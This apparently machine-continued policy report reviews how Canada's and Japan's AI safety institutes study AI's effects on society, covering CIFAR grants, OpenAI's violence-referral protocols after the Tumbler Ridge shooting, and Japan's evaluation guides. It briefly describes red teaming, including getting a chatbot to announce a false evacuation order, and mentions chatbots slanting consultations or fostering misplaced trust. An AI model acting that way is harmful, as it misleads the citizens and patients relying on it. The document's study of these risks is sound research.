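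Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson of the University of Waterloo study public consultations, in which governments ask citizens for their views before making a decision. Participants increasingly get their information from AI, and a model that favours one option could influence the result without anyone noticing. Human reviewers are often too slow to check the material, so the researchers will test AI "red-team" safeguards that look for biased information and counteract it while people are deliberating. The name comes from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful or faulty output.

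Their project combines large survey experiments with mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to discuss a policy in depth. The surveys have enough participants to detect a small shift in opinion, but each person reads and answers alone. The mini-publics complement them by letting people argue with each other, and one sceptical participant may do as much to expose a slanted answer as any software. If the safeguard works, consultation organisers will have a reason to use it, but they still won't know how often AI has already skewed a real consultation in Canada.

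Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, examines what he calls "performative empathy". Chatbots can express concern for a patient, and this can improve a medical conversation, but it may also lead patients to trust advice that they ought to question. Inzlicht will run large experiments to find out which features of a chatbot's language cause misplaced trust. He plans to analyse the decisions with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how willing they are to accept advice at all. The two standard measures are:

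d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good advice that people accept, and F is the share of bad advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad, while a lower c means that they accept more of both.

Suppose patients accept 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad advice from a chatbot with a neutral tone. Then d′ is about 1.68 and c is 0. If they accept 90% of the good advice and 40% of the bad when the tone is warm, d′ falls to about 1.53 and c to about −0.51. The warm tone has made them only slightly worse at judging the advice, but much readier to accept it. A hospital could respond to this readiness with a warning before risky decisions, whereas poor judgement would call for better explanations. Inzlicht wants to design such interruptions, or "circuit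 breakers", with other experts. The experiments could reveal a mechanism of harm, but not how many patients in Canada it has harmed.

### Courts and dialects

The two larger teams build tools. One, led by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, works on synthetic content in the courts. Anyone can now produce a fake photograph or video in minutes, whereas forging evidence used to take time and money. Lawyers and people who represent themselves also file documents written by chatbots, and some of these documents refer to things that do not exist. Courts cannot always afford an expert to examine a suspicious exhibit, so the team proposes a free, open-source system that judges, court staff and parties to a case could use themselves.

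Grossman wants the tool to identify when its answers are uncertain. This is a sound requirement because, as she says, a person may go to jail because of a video. If a detector returned a verdict on every exhibit, a judge might rely on its weakest guesses as much as on its best. The team told Brooks that even getting 50, 60 or 70% of the way towards ruling out synthetic content would help a great deal. The announced plan covers only the tool, but a court service that adopted it could also log every exhibit the tool flagged and use those logs, together with a yearly audit of a random sample of exhibits, to estimate how common fakes are.

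The other team, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, works on Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak, mainly in West Africa. Models trained on standard English often mistake it for offensive language. A social network that uses such a model may delete harmless posts, and a public service that uses one may treat Pidgin speakers worse than others. The team will create what it describes as the first benchmarks of bias and safety for Pidgin, with help from a network of citizens in Nigeria. Canada's International Development Research Centre shares the cost.

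Unlike most of the other work, a benchmark is easy to repeat. Anyone could run the same Pidgin sentences through each new model and publish the share it wrongly marks as toxic. But a falling error rate in new models would not show whether platforms had replaced their older ones, or whether they still deleted more posts from Pidgin speakers than from others. Most of the people affected live outside Canada, though Ogbuokiri hopes the method will help immigrant and Indigenous communities in Canada who speak other varieties of English.

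### The National Research Council and the agenda on synthetic content

Besides deepfake detection, the National Research Council's 13 projects for the institute cover safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and model benchmarks and evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. At the launch, the government also intended this stream to address national security (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*).

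These subjects concern how systems perform, as does Canada's work with other institutes. For example, Singapore and the UK led tests of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The Canadian institute has also signed an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists the institute's first blog post, published in July 2026, on what evaluators should report about their tests.

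In one respect, the National Research Council would suit monitoring better than CIFAR's grant holders do. As a permanent agency that takes on work at the government's request, it could repeat the same measurement every year without persuading a panel that the idea was original. But its specialists in this stream work on software and machines, so the government would probably need to bring in survey statisticians.

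The institute's most explicit interest in society as a whole appears in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. Canada and Australia led the work on the agenda, which is dated 14 July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, 2025). Of the network's ten members, all except the United States supported the non-binding agenda.

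The agenda sorts the harms into abusive content such as sexual images of children, fraud and impersonation, and a general loss of trust when people can no longer tell real material from fake. Much of it covers ways to reveal where content comes from, such as watermarks, which are signals hidden in images or text that software can detect. It also describes the weaknesses of these methods. Attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, and translating a text removes its watermark. Detectors that look for traces in the content itself are more likely to flag essays by people writing in English as a second language.

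One of the agenda's four research priorities is to find out how synthetic content is spreading and what "systemic impacts" it is having, for instance on public trust. The network admits to "very little understanding" of the effect on trust. It proposes a framework to classify types of synthetic content by their impact on trust, and more research on how people interpret labels. It does not propose a common survey question, which would have let nine governments compare their results.

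CIFAR's call for proposals of October 2025 then repeated the question almost word for word and added examples, such as fraud and attempts to sway political opinions. None of the eight projects that CIFAR selected sets out to measure how synthetic content is spreading among Canadians. Perhaps no researcher proposed this, or the proposals were weak. It would also have been an ambitious plan on C$70,000 a year. In the following round, CIFAR offered much more money for work on synthetic content but excluded proposals that mainly sought knowledge. Neither type of grant was therefore well suited to a question that the Canadian government had helped to put on an international agenda.

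### How the projects fare against the four conditions

The table shows what each of the seven projects measures or builds, whether its plan includes repetition, and how much CIFAR pays for it. The funding figures for the four experiments are the maximum the call allowed.

| Project | What it measures or builds | Repetition in the plan | CIFAR's funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Foreign propaganda online | Ongoing scans, with changing coverage | C$100,000 for one year |
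| Godbout and colleagues | How well AI corrects false beliefs | None described | Up to C$140,000 over two years |
| Sevi and Mekik | How repeated chatbot conversations affect political attitudes | Several waves with the same voters | Up to C$140,000 over two years |
| Wynes and Johnson | How well safeguards limit AI persuasion | None described | Up to C$140,000 over two years |
| Inzlicht | How simulated empathy affects trust and decisions | None described | Up to C$140,000 over two years |
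| Courts team | A tool to identify synthetic evidence | None described | C$700,000 over two years |
| Dialect team | Benchmarks and an audit toolkit for Nigerian Pidgin | Anyone could rerun the benchmarks | C$700,000 over two years |

The programme does reasonably well on publication. Lowey reported that its work will generally be public and open source. University researchers also have their own reasons to publish. The formal requirements are weaker. The call requires reports to CIFAR after the first year and within 45 days of the project's end, as well as presentations to the research council and at an annual meeting, but it sets no deadline for making the data public.

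None of the projects has lasting funding. CIPHER may survive as a company, but a company can change its product or close, and its customers may not want it to publish everything. Funding for the other projects lasts two years at most.

### Why the experiment with several waves comes closest

Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are studying what happens when people repeatedly talk about politics with the same chatbot. Earlier experiments found that a single conversation can change beliefs, but far less is known about repeated ones. Familiarity might make people more open to persuasion, or they might grow tired of the chatbot's arguments. The researchers will survey the same nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare people who have repeated conversations with people who have only one.

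The researchers also want to separate two reasons why a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might be persuasive: it can build something like a relationship, and it can choose arguments that suit the person. They could give one group a familiar chatbot that uses standard arguments and another group a chatbot that draws on what each person said before. If the second changed more minds, tailoring would be the likely cause. The project will also look for spillover, meaning changes in attitudes beyond the topic of the conversation.

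Of the seven, this design is the most like monitoring, because it concerns an effect on people, its sample represents Canadian voters, and respondents are questioned more than once. Following the same people also makes changes easier to detect, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. If the correlation between their first and second answers is 0.7, the sample needed to detect a rise from 10% to 12% falls from 3,830 people to roughly 1,150.

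But an experiment measures what a chatbot does to people whom researchers have asked to use it. The effect on the whole population also depends on how many people use chatbots in that way. As a rough approximation:

average change in the population = share of voters who use chatbots this way × average change among those users

Suppose repeated conversations with a chatbot move attitudes by 4 points on a 100-point scale. If 10% of voters have such conversations, the average attitude among voters moves by 0.4 points. If 30% do, it moves by 1.2 points. The effect on society has tripled, but repeating the experiment would still show a 4-point shift. The calculation assumes that chatbots push everyone in the same direction. If they pushed half of their users to the left and half to the right, the average would not change, even though voters had moved further apart.

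Another difficulty is that Sevi and Mekik can't stop people in the comparison group from using ChatGPT at home. As chatbots become part of daily life, the experiment increasingly measures the effect of some extra conversations in the study on people who already have many elsewhere. It might then find almost no effect even if chatbots as a whole had changed political attitudes a great deal.

The treatment also makes part of the sample unrepresentative. After several conversations designed to persuade them, participants no longer think quite as other voters do, as intended. Only those who had no such conversations could represent the electorate, and even they would become less typical over time as some dropped out and new voters came of age.

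Still, the experiment estimates the effect of a given amount of chatbot use separately from the effects of the campaign, the economy or a scandal, which a population survey cannot do. Combining that estimate with a yearly survey of how many Canadians discuss politics with chatbots, and how often, would give an estimate of the effect across the country.

Sevi and Mekik's project could start such a survey if someone kept the questionnaire, added new respondents each year and asked them about their own use of chatbots. The grant is small for that purpose. C$70,000 spread over 3,830 new respondents a year comes to about C$18 each, before researchers' pay. With a panel of 1,150 people, it comes to about C$61 each, which might cover a short questionnaire, but only for the two years the grant lasts.

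## What did Canada's institute do after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and how did its task change in 2026?

In March 2026, as the last of CIFAR's social-science projects began, Canada's institute took on the far more urgent task of examining how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deals with users who may be planning violence. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wanted the institute to look into this because OpenAI had banned one such user the previous summer without telling the police, and in February she carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

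### The shooting and OpenAI's earlier decision

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa.

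Two days after that meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Solomon. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

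OpenAI had since loosened its criteria so reviewers could refer a user who never mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of people who repeatedly break the rules, and regular checks of the automated system's thresholds. She offered to work with the Canadian government on the criteria for referrals but did not mention the institute.

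Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" and argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, however, told BetaKit in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* that lower, mandatory thresholds could harm privacy, and compared them to asking Google to monitor people's e-mail. The commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike e-mail, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

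### What the minister wanted the institute to examine

Solomon held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. Afterwards Solomon announced that OpenAI would write a report on its new systems for identifying "high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators", and that he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise his office. The Canadian Press instead reported, in paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), that the institute would examine the company's model. By April, Solomon was talking about OpenAI's "protocols".

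Examining the model would reveal different things from examining the protocols. To examine the model, testers would send ChatGPT messages as an imaginary user in a violent state of mind and record its answers. To examine the protocols, they would read the rules for referring a user to the police and check how consistently reviewers apply them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software had flagged the account, but people decided not to take it further. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that decision, which Marc Miller, the culture minister, called "fundamentally a human error".

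As of early March, OpenAI had not shown the user's conversation with ChatGPT to the public or the Canadian government, BetaKit reported, so outsiders could not tell whether the chatbot had discouraged the user, ignored the danger or made things worse.

On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report (Karadeglija, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Four days later, he told senators that the institute would report back to him so that the government could decide what regulation would be suitable (transcript in Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

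At the end of the month he took back part of this, saying that access was not complete and that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). The talks covered sensitive information about algorithms.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute does not appear to have published a report on OpenAI by early December 2026. In July, its website listed a blog post and several international documents, but nothing about the company. The institute may have advised Solomon privately, since he had asked it to report to him and had not promised to publish the result. But there is no public confirmation that it finished the work, so it is not known how much of OpenAI's procedure it saw.

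### Access without a legal right

OpenAI's cooperation seems to have been voluntary. Speaking to senators, Solomon called his demands "five important requests" and cited no law requiring the company to open its files. He also did not mention a signed agreement with OpenAI like the one between the institute and Cohere.

He did have the threat of new legislation. In March he told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", and this pressure probably helped get the company to listen to the institute. It is less clear what else the pressure achieved. BetaKit noted that Altman's promises closely resembled those in O'Leary's letter, and OpenAI did not specifically confirm the main addition, a review of past cases under the new criteria.

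Taylor Owen of McGill University, a member of the government's expert group on online safety, thought the whole approach was wrong. "Regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it," he told Osman. The minister's position was also partly circular. He wanted to see OpenAI's information before regulating, but without regulation the institute had to negotiate for it, so a company could delay a law by answering slowly.

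Solomon argued that the government should wait because "hard cases make bad laws" and officials did not understand how OpenAI set its threshold for contacting the police. That is a fair reason to study the procedures first. In April the government had not decided whether its planned law on online harms would cover chatbots. On 4 June, without waiting for a published review, the Prime Minister promised rules to protect "social media and chatbot users".

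Courts can order a company to release records that the institute had to ask for. By 4 December, a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in litigation over the shooting, Catherine McIntyre reported in The Logic. Such an order may, however, give the records only to the parties in the case.

### What a review of one company can show

With full access to OpenAI, the institute could have several reviewers independently judge the same 200 flagged conversations and measure how often they agreed. If one reviewer would call the police in 10 cases and another in 40, the written criteria would be too vague. The institute could also check whether, as O'Leary wrote, the new criteria would have led to a referral in June 2025.

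A review could inform the dispute between Eby and Geist too. Solomon told senators that AI companies go through 2.5 billion messages a day. If software flagged one message in a million, human reviewers would have 2,500 to read every day, or more than 900,000 a year. Most of the people who wrote them would presumably never hurt anyone. Only the companies and the police have the figures to work out how many more users a looser threshold would send to the police, and how many of those users would turn out to be dangerous.

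The closest thing to a count was Solomon's demand that OpenAI look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, reported in March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Suppose the company found 10,000 flagged accounts and would have referred 50 of them under the old criteria and 200 under the new ones. Because both figures cover the same accounts, comparing them would show how much the rules had changed.

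It would not show whether dangerous conversations had become more common. If OpenAI referred 300 accounts the next year, the reason might be a larger number of violent users, but it might also be more users overall or more sensitive software. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to apply the same criteria each year to a random sample of conversations, including some that the software had not flagged, and express the result as a rate per million users. The sample would also have to cover other companies' chatbots, since OpenAI's records don't cover their users.

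Even a good series of this kind would measure what people tell chatbots and wouldn't show what chatbots lead people to do, because someone who already intends to commit violence may talk about it to a chatbot or to anyone else. Mass shootings are also too rare in Canada for a yearly count to show whether chatbots influence them.

Lawsuits provide another, rougher record. Most of the legal filings NPR reviewed over physical harm involving chatbot users concerned ChatGPT, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). This may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity, and the filings leave out everyone who did not sue.

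The direct contact between OpenAI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, might be the most practical starting point. The police could publish the number of referrals every year, along with any changes to the criteria and the number of cases that led to an investigation. They could ask the same of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Solomon had also begun to question its managers about how they escalate dangerous cases. None of the commitments published in February and March included such figures.

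### The C$50 million in the June strategy

The government broadened the institute's task in its new AI strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) promises C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to "track emerging AI risks", advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

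The sum equals the institute's founding budget, but it is most likely new money. In a September 2025 briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada called the first C$50 million an "initial investment" over five years from 2024, so it still had about half its term to run. In the same list of actions, the department also promised to "renew" funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme but to "expand" the institute's capabilities, which suggests an addition to the existing funding.

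The pledge sets no period for the spending and does not divide the money among CIFAR, the National Research Council and the department. Spread evenly over five years, it would give the institute another C$10 million a year. Even at C$100 per respondent, a yearly survey of 3,830 people would cost about C$383,000, less than 4% of that annual amount. The new money could therefore pay for the institute to measure AI's effects on Canadians regularly, if the government wanted it to.

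Whether it does depends on what "emerging AI risks" means, which the department did not define in the pledge. The institute might track what new models can do, for example in cyber-attacks. It might also collect reports of incidents, since the same part of the strategy mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents". The term could also include harm to society, such as the deepfakes and election misinformation that the strategy discusses a page earlier.

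The third reading is the least likely. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government assigned tracking AI's "societal, labour market, and economic impacts" to Statistics Canada, so the drafters evidently knew how to ask for such measurement. In the launch announcement, the Prime Minister mentioned only model evaluations as the institute's expanded role.

Still, "track" goes further than the institute's original remit to assess risks, because tracking a risk means returning to it after a first assessment. But the government used the word "transparent" only for the evaluations, so the institute could track emerging risks for years and share the results only with ministers.

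### The July guidance on reporting evaluations

On 8 July, the Canadian AI Safety Institute published its first public guidance, a blog post entitled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post is addressed to evaluators, researchers and the public, and is meant to help people understand evaluation results, trust them and use them responsibly.

Such guidance is needed because a hospital or school can do little with a developer's claim that its chatbot responded safely to, say, 95% of messages about violence unless it knows which version the developer tested, in which languages, and who decided what counted as safe. A chatbot might do well on single messages in English and badly in a long conversation in French. With these details, another team could also repeat the test on the next version and see whether the score had really changed.

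The guidance therefore supports the "transparent evaluations" in the June strategy and is still about testing AI systems. The same principle would be useful for the OpenAI review. The institute could publish which procedures it examined, how many cases it saw and what the company withheld, without releasing anyone's conversations.

### The partnership with the United Kingdom

On 13 October, while Solomon was visiting London, Canada and the UK renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024, before Canada's institute existed. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will work together on security standards and share more information. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them, and will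 explore lending each other staff and coordinating evaluations.

The new emphasis on security fits the concerns Solomon faced at home. When he appeared before the Senate in April, the first question was whether Canadian agencies would get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in computer systems. Solomon replied that the institute was taking part in discussions with Anthropic. A small institute that has to deal with such a model and OpenAI's protocols in the same month may have little time for slower work on AI's effects on society.

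One of the partnership's aims is "furthering societal resilience", which the governments explained only briefly as sharing lessons on how to strengthen their societies and economies. This aim could lead Canada's institute into research on society, because its British partner already has a research area called Societal Resilience. The two institutes could, for instance, run the same survey before and after a public warning campaign, but the announcement contains no such plan.

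Some of what the two sides share will also stay secret, because they intend to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Secrecy makes sense for a newly discovered way to attack a power grid, but figures on fraud or public trust would need a separate, public outlet.

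## Does Japan's institute track the effects of AI on society?

Japan's institute publishes far more than Canada's, including an annual national report on AI safety. Most of its publications help companies test their own AI systems. In 2025, the institute commissioned one broad study of AI's effects on society, which it apparently has not repeated. Its annual reports contain no figures on how AI affects people in Japan. The closest thing to monitoring is a survey of people who use AI at work, which the institute's host agency, IPA, has carried out twice.

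### From a perspective to a test

In September 2024 the institute published a guide to the perspectives companies should use to evaluate an AI system, and it revised the guide in March 2025. The guide covers systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists ten perspectives and the state a system should reach under each.

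| Perspective | Desired state of the system |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | It holds back harmful information, such as advice on terrorism, and offensive language |
| Misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | It has a mechanism for checking facts and does not easily manipulate users |
| Fairness and inclusion | It shows no harmful bias, and all users can easily understand it |
| High-risk and unintended use | It protects people's safety and rights even in high-risk uses, and unintended uses cause no serious harm |
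| Privacy | It protects data according to how sensitive they are |
| Security | Attackers cannot make it leak secrets, alter it or shut it down |
| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an output, as far as is technically reasonable |
| Robustness | It gives stable answers to garbled, mistaken or hostile input |
| Data quality | Its data are in good order, and their history is on record |
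| Verifiability | Testers can check it at every stage from training to use |

Misinformation and fairness are the closest of these to a social question. Suppose a prefecture wants a chatbot to inform residents after an earthquake. Testers could write 100 questions that each contain a false rumour, such as "Now that the tap water is poisoned, where can I get bottled water?", and count how often the chatbot accepts the rumour. If it accepts 12, the developers could make it check the prefecture's announcements before it answers, which is the kind of fact-checking mechanism the institute wants. Even if that reduced the number to three, the prefecture still wouldn't know how many residents had believed a rumour after the last earthquake, or how many of them had got it from a chatbot.

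Testers could check fairness by giving an AI system pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and counting how often it ranks the man higher. The effect on women's employment would also depend on how many employers used the system and how closely they followed its rankings.

The institute also has a guide to red teaming. In the earthquake example, a red team might pose as a government official and try to get the chatbot to announce a false evacuation order. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute tried the method on a prototype AI system and added detailed procedures to the guide in March 2025, so companies can now follow the same steps.

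### Tools for companies and a careful robot

In September 2025 the institute released the AI safety evaluation environment, a set of free software and test data based on the two guides. The software is open source, so companies can run it without telling the institute what they find. A month later the institute set up a task force in which Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, Microsoft and other companies tried the software and discussed how to improve it.

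The task force's April 2026 report mostly describes companies' difficulties with testing. Companies lack clear thresholds, so nobody can say whether three accepted rumours in 100 are few enough. They find it hard to justify the cost because the return on safety work is difficult to quantify. The test data also cover too few uses and too few specifically Japanese concerns, such as public morality and risks related to age. The task force pointed out that companies have to consider how much risk society will tolerate. A survey could help measure that tolerance, but the task force's next agenda item is a plan for developing the tool.

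More than 30 organisations take part in the Japan AI Safety Institute's working groups, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). In slides for a Cabinet Office working group, the institute said the groups' long-term aim is to spread AI smoothly through each industry so that it can help with problems such as medical care, labour and an ageing population. The institute also expects guides and test results from specialists in each field to make AI more acceptable to the public.

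One example in the slides is a care robot that should avoid escalators when pushing a wheelchair but may use one when holding a child's hand. The institute wants to use generative AI to simulate many such situations and show that the probability of a dangerous choice stays below a tolerable limit. This is a sensible way to test a robot before it is used, but finding out whether such robots had made care homes safer would require comparing injuries in homes with and without them.

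The institute described its work so far as "making the ruler" and said it would have to start using it to measure AI from fiscal 2026, which began in April. If it asked the leading chatbots the same questions every year and published the scores, it would have a proper time series, but the series would track AI systems rather than their effects on society.

### The 2025 study of AI's effects on society

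The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025) examines how AI affects institutions, industries and people who don't use it. The institute's earlier guides had concentrated on direct effects on users. The contractor NRI SecureTechnologies did the research for the report.

The researchers began with about 50 sources, roughly 70% of them news reports. They picked the 20 that described the effects they considered most serious, most likely and most specific to AI, and grouped them into 12 topics. The topics include over-reliance on chatbots, biased output, employment, economic inequality, misinformation, cultural diversity and energy use. They also interviewed two organisations about each of five topics.

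This is a reasonable way to list problems but a much weaker way to describe Japanese society, because newspapers report the suicide of a chatbot user but are unlikely to report an ordinary conversation with one. The institute acknowledged that its ten interviews reflected the views of individual organisations and that its list of topics was incomplete.

The report does contain some figures on the public, all from other people's research. For example, the advertising company Dentsu surveyed 1,000 people in Japan in 2025. About 65% said they could share their feelings with AI, and 41.9% of the teenagers talked to it at least once a week. The institute doesn't control whether Dentsu asks the same questions again.

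In interviews on misinformation, a fact-checking organisation said it thought AI-made falsehoods had become more numerous and more convincing since the second half of 2024. It had no statistics, because checking whether AI made something is difficult and is not its main work. A news organisation reported little direct effect from generative AI so far and no increase in its fact-checking work, though its reporters found deepfakes increasingly hard to recognise. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a newsroom that goes to primary sources may be well protected from falsehoods that spread on YouTube and TikTok.

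The institute concluded that it would be important to investigate "the actual extent of the damage" from AI-made misinformation. It also suggested studying how the use of AI influences inequality. By October 2025 it had identified these two of the missing measurements, but it had not assigned either to anyone or set a date. It had commissioned the study to help plan its own work and the next revision of its two guides, as it explained in the report's announcement, Japan AI Safety Institute's *「AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書」の公開* (2025).

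### The annual report and the factsheet

The *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan* covers the Japan AI Safety Institute's own activities, as the institute said in its July 2026 slides, although its title makes it look like the institute's best candidate for sustained monitoring. The institute has published the report for 2024 and 2025 and intends to continue every year.

The 2025 edition, published on 31 March 2026, covers the institute's guides, tools, working groups, meetings and contributions to international standards. It mentions a guidebook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer, another on responding to AI incidents and a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Its figures are counts of staff and participants, such as the about 100 people who attended the task force's public meeting and the 11 industry groups that joined discussions on AI security. The report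 doesn't give the number or share of people in Japan whom AI has harmed, helped or put out of work. It describes the 2025 study of AI's effects in one paragraph and leaves out the findings.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's accompanying *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is a reference list of principles, laws, guidelines and public bodies. It covers copyright, drones and road traffic, and lists guidelines on AI in schools, hospitals, farming and defence. In the entry on Japan's AI law, the institute writes that "many people are worried about the risks caused by AI" but does not say how many. The factsheet has no population figure either.

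Both documents help companies find out which rules apply, and comparing two editions would show how Japanese policy has changed. The institute could quite easily turn the annual report into a monitoring report by adding a page with the same few figures each year, such as the share of adults who had lost money to a scam that used a faked voice. Someone would have to collect the figures, but not necessarily the institute's own staff.

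### A survey that IPA repeated

In a short entry in the annual report, the institute describes a questionnaire survey as a "fixed-point observation" of how people in Japan use AI. The term means measuring repeatedly at the same place, which is close to what a statistician would call monitoring. IPA's Security Center ran the survey. It questioned 1,600 people who use AI at work for *AIの動作・分析・利用方法の説明に関するアンケート調査* (2025), a survey on how companies explain AI to its users. In March 2026 it questioned 2,000 people, and it published the results in June in *AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査* (2026).

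Most questions ask whether people know how an AI system reached its result, who should explain it to them, and in what form. Some relate more closely to AI's effects on society. In 2026, 33.0% of respondents were worried that AI would change or eliminate some of their work, and 38.5% were worried that skills built up over the years would not be passed on. Among respondents in medicine and care, 44% were worried about losing skills in this way. IPA did not ask about either worry in the first round, so there is no trend yet.

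Other answers can be compared over time. The share of respondents who said their workplace lacked the knowledge and skills to use AI fell by 7 percentage points to 54.4%, while the share who reported a lack of information about such skills rose by 10 points to 54.9%. If the samples of 1,600 and 2,000 people were both random, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.3 points.

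But IPA recruited respondents to its web survey by quota, and it changed the quotas between rounds. It repeated the survey partly because the first round had included too few people in their twenties. In the second, each age group made up a fifth of the respondents. Suppose that 40% of people in their twenties and 20% of everyone else use AI to automate work several days a week. If people in their twenties make up 5% of the first sample and 20% of the second, the overall share rises from 21% to 24% even though nobody has changed their habits. IPA itself suspected such an effect when frequent use of AI for automation rose by 10 points. It could reduce the problem by comparing each age group with the same age group in the earlier round.

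The survey also leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI at work, including anyone who lost a job because of AI. By design, half of the respondents work in manufacturing and half in large companies, so the results don't represent the Japanese workforce. Respondents who worry about losing skills may not have lost any. IPA could measure AI's effects more directly by asking whether AI had taken over any of the respondent's tasks in the past 12 months.

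### How the outputs fare against the four conditions

| Output | Measures an effect on society | Same measure repeated | Public | Owner and lasting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides, evaluation tool and working groups | No, properties of systems | Anyone can rerun the tests | Guides and tool are, companies' results need not be | The institute |
| 2025 study of AI's effects | Partly, through other people's figures | No | Yes | A single commissioned project |
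| Annual report and factsheet | No | Yearly, but without a measure | Yes | The institute |
| IPA's survey | Mostly use, practices and worries | Two rounds, with different quotas | Yes | IPA, with no budget named |

None of these outputs passes the test. The annual report has the required schedule and owner but doesn't measure anything in society. The 2025 study covers the right subject but has no second round. IPA's survey comes closest, and it might have earned credit as a first wave if IPA had fixed the quotas and announced a date and budget for the next round. The June results included neither a date nor a budget. The institute also can't take much credit for the survey, which belongs to another part of its host agency.

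### What the AI law and the Basic Plan ask for

Japan's AI law requires the government to look into harm from AI. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law in May 2025, mainly to promote the technology, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. Article 16 requires the government to collect information on how AI is developing and being used, analyse cases in which AI has infringed someone's rights or interests, and advise companies and others based on the results, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on plans to revise the law.

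The institute's role is to provide technical support for these investigations, and it names deepfakes and copyright infringement as examples. If pupils circulated a sexual deepfake of a classmate, the institute might help to find out which tool had produced the image and why the tool's safeguards had failed. The government could learn from ten such cases what to ask of the tool's developer. It still wouldn't know what share of pupils had become victims, because nobody would have asked the pupils who never complained.

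The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted under the same law on 23 December 2025, goes a little further by calling for a much stronger institute that tests AI models and finds out how AI's risks are playing out in practice. The second task could well include a survey of the public, but the institute itself plans to focus on other work. It wants to collect cases of AI use and AI incidents in areas such as power grids and transport, evaluate how people could abuse the most advanced models, and share information on AI-driven cyberattacks with other agencies. Its most concrete task on disinformation is supporting deepfake investigations.

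The plan also calls for the government to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. In March 2026, three months later, the institute still had about 30 people, including part-timers, as it did in January 2025. Doubling the staff would bring it to about 60. The institute says its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office each have about 60 people, and the British institute about 200. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo.

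More staff would help with monitoring only if some of them knew how to run surveys. In March 2026 the institute had six teams, which covered planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. By July its slides showed three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Neither structure had a team for statistics or for AI's effects on society, though a survey specialist would fit into the evaluation and research team.

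### The proposal to add penalties

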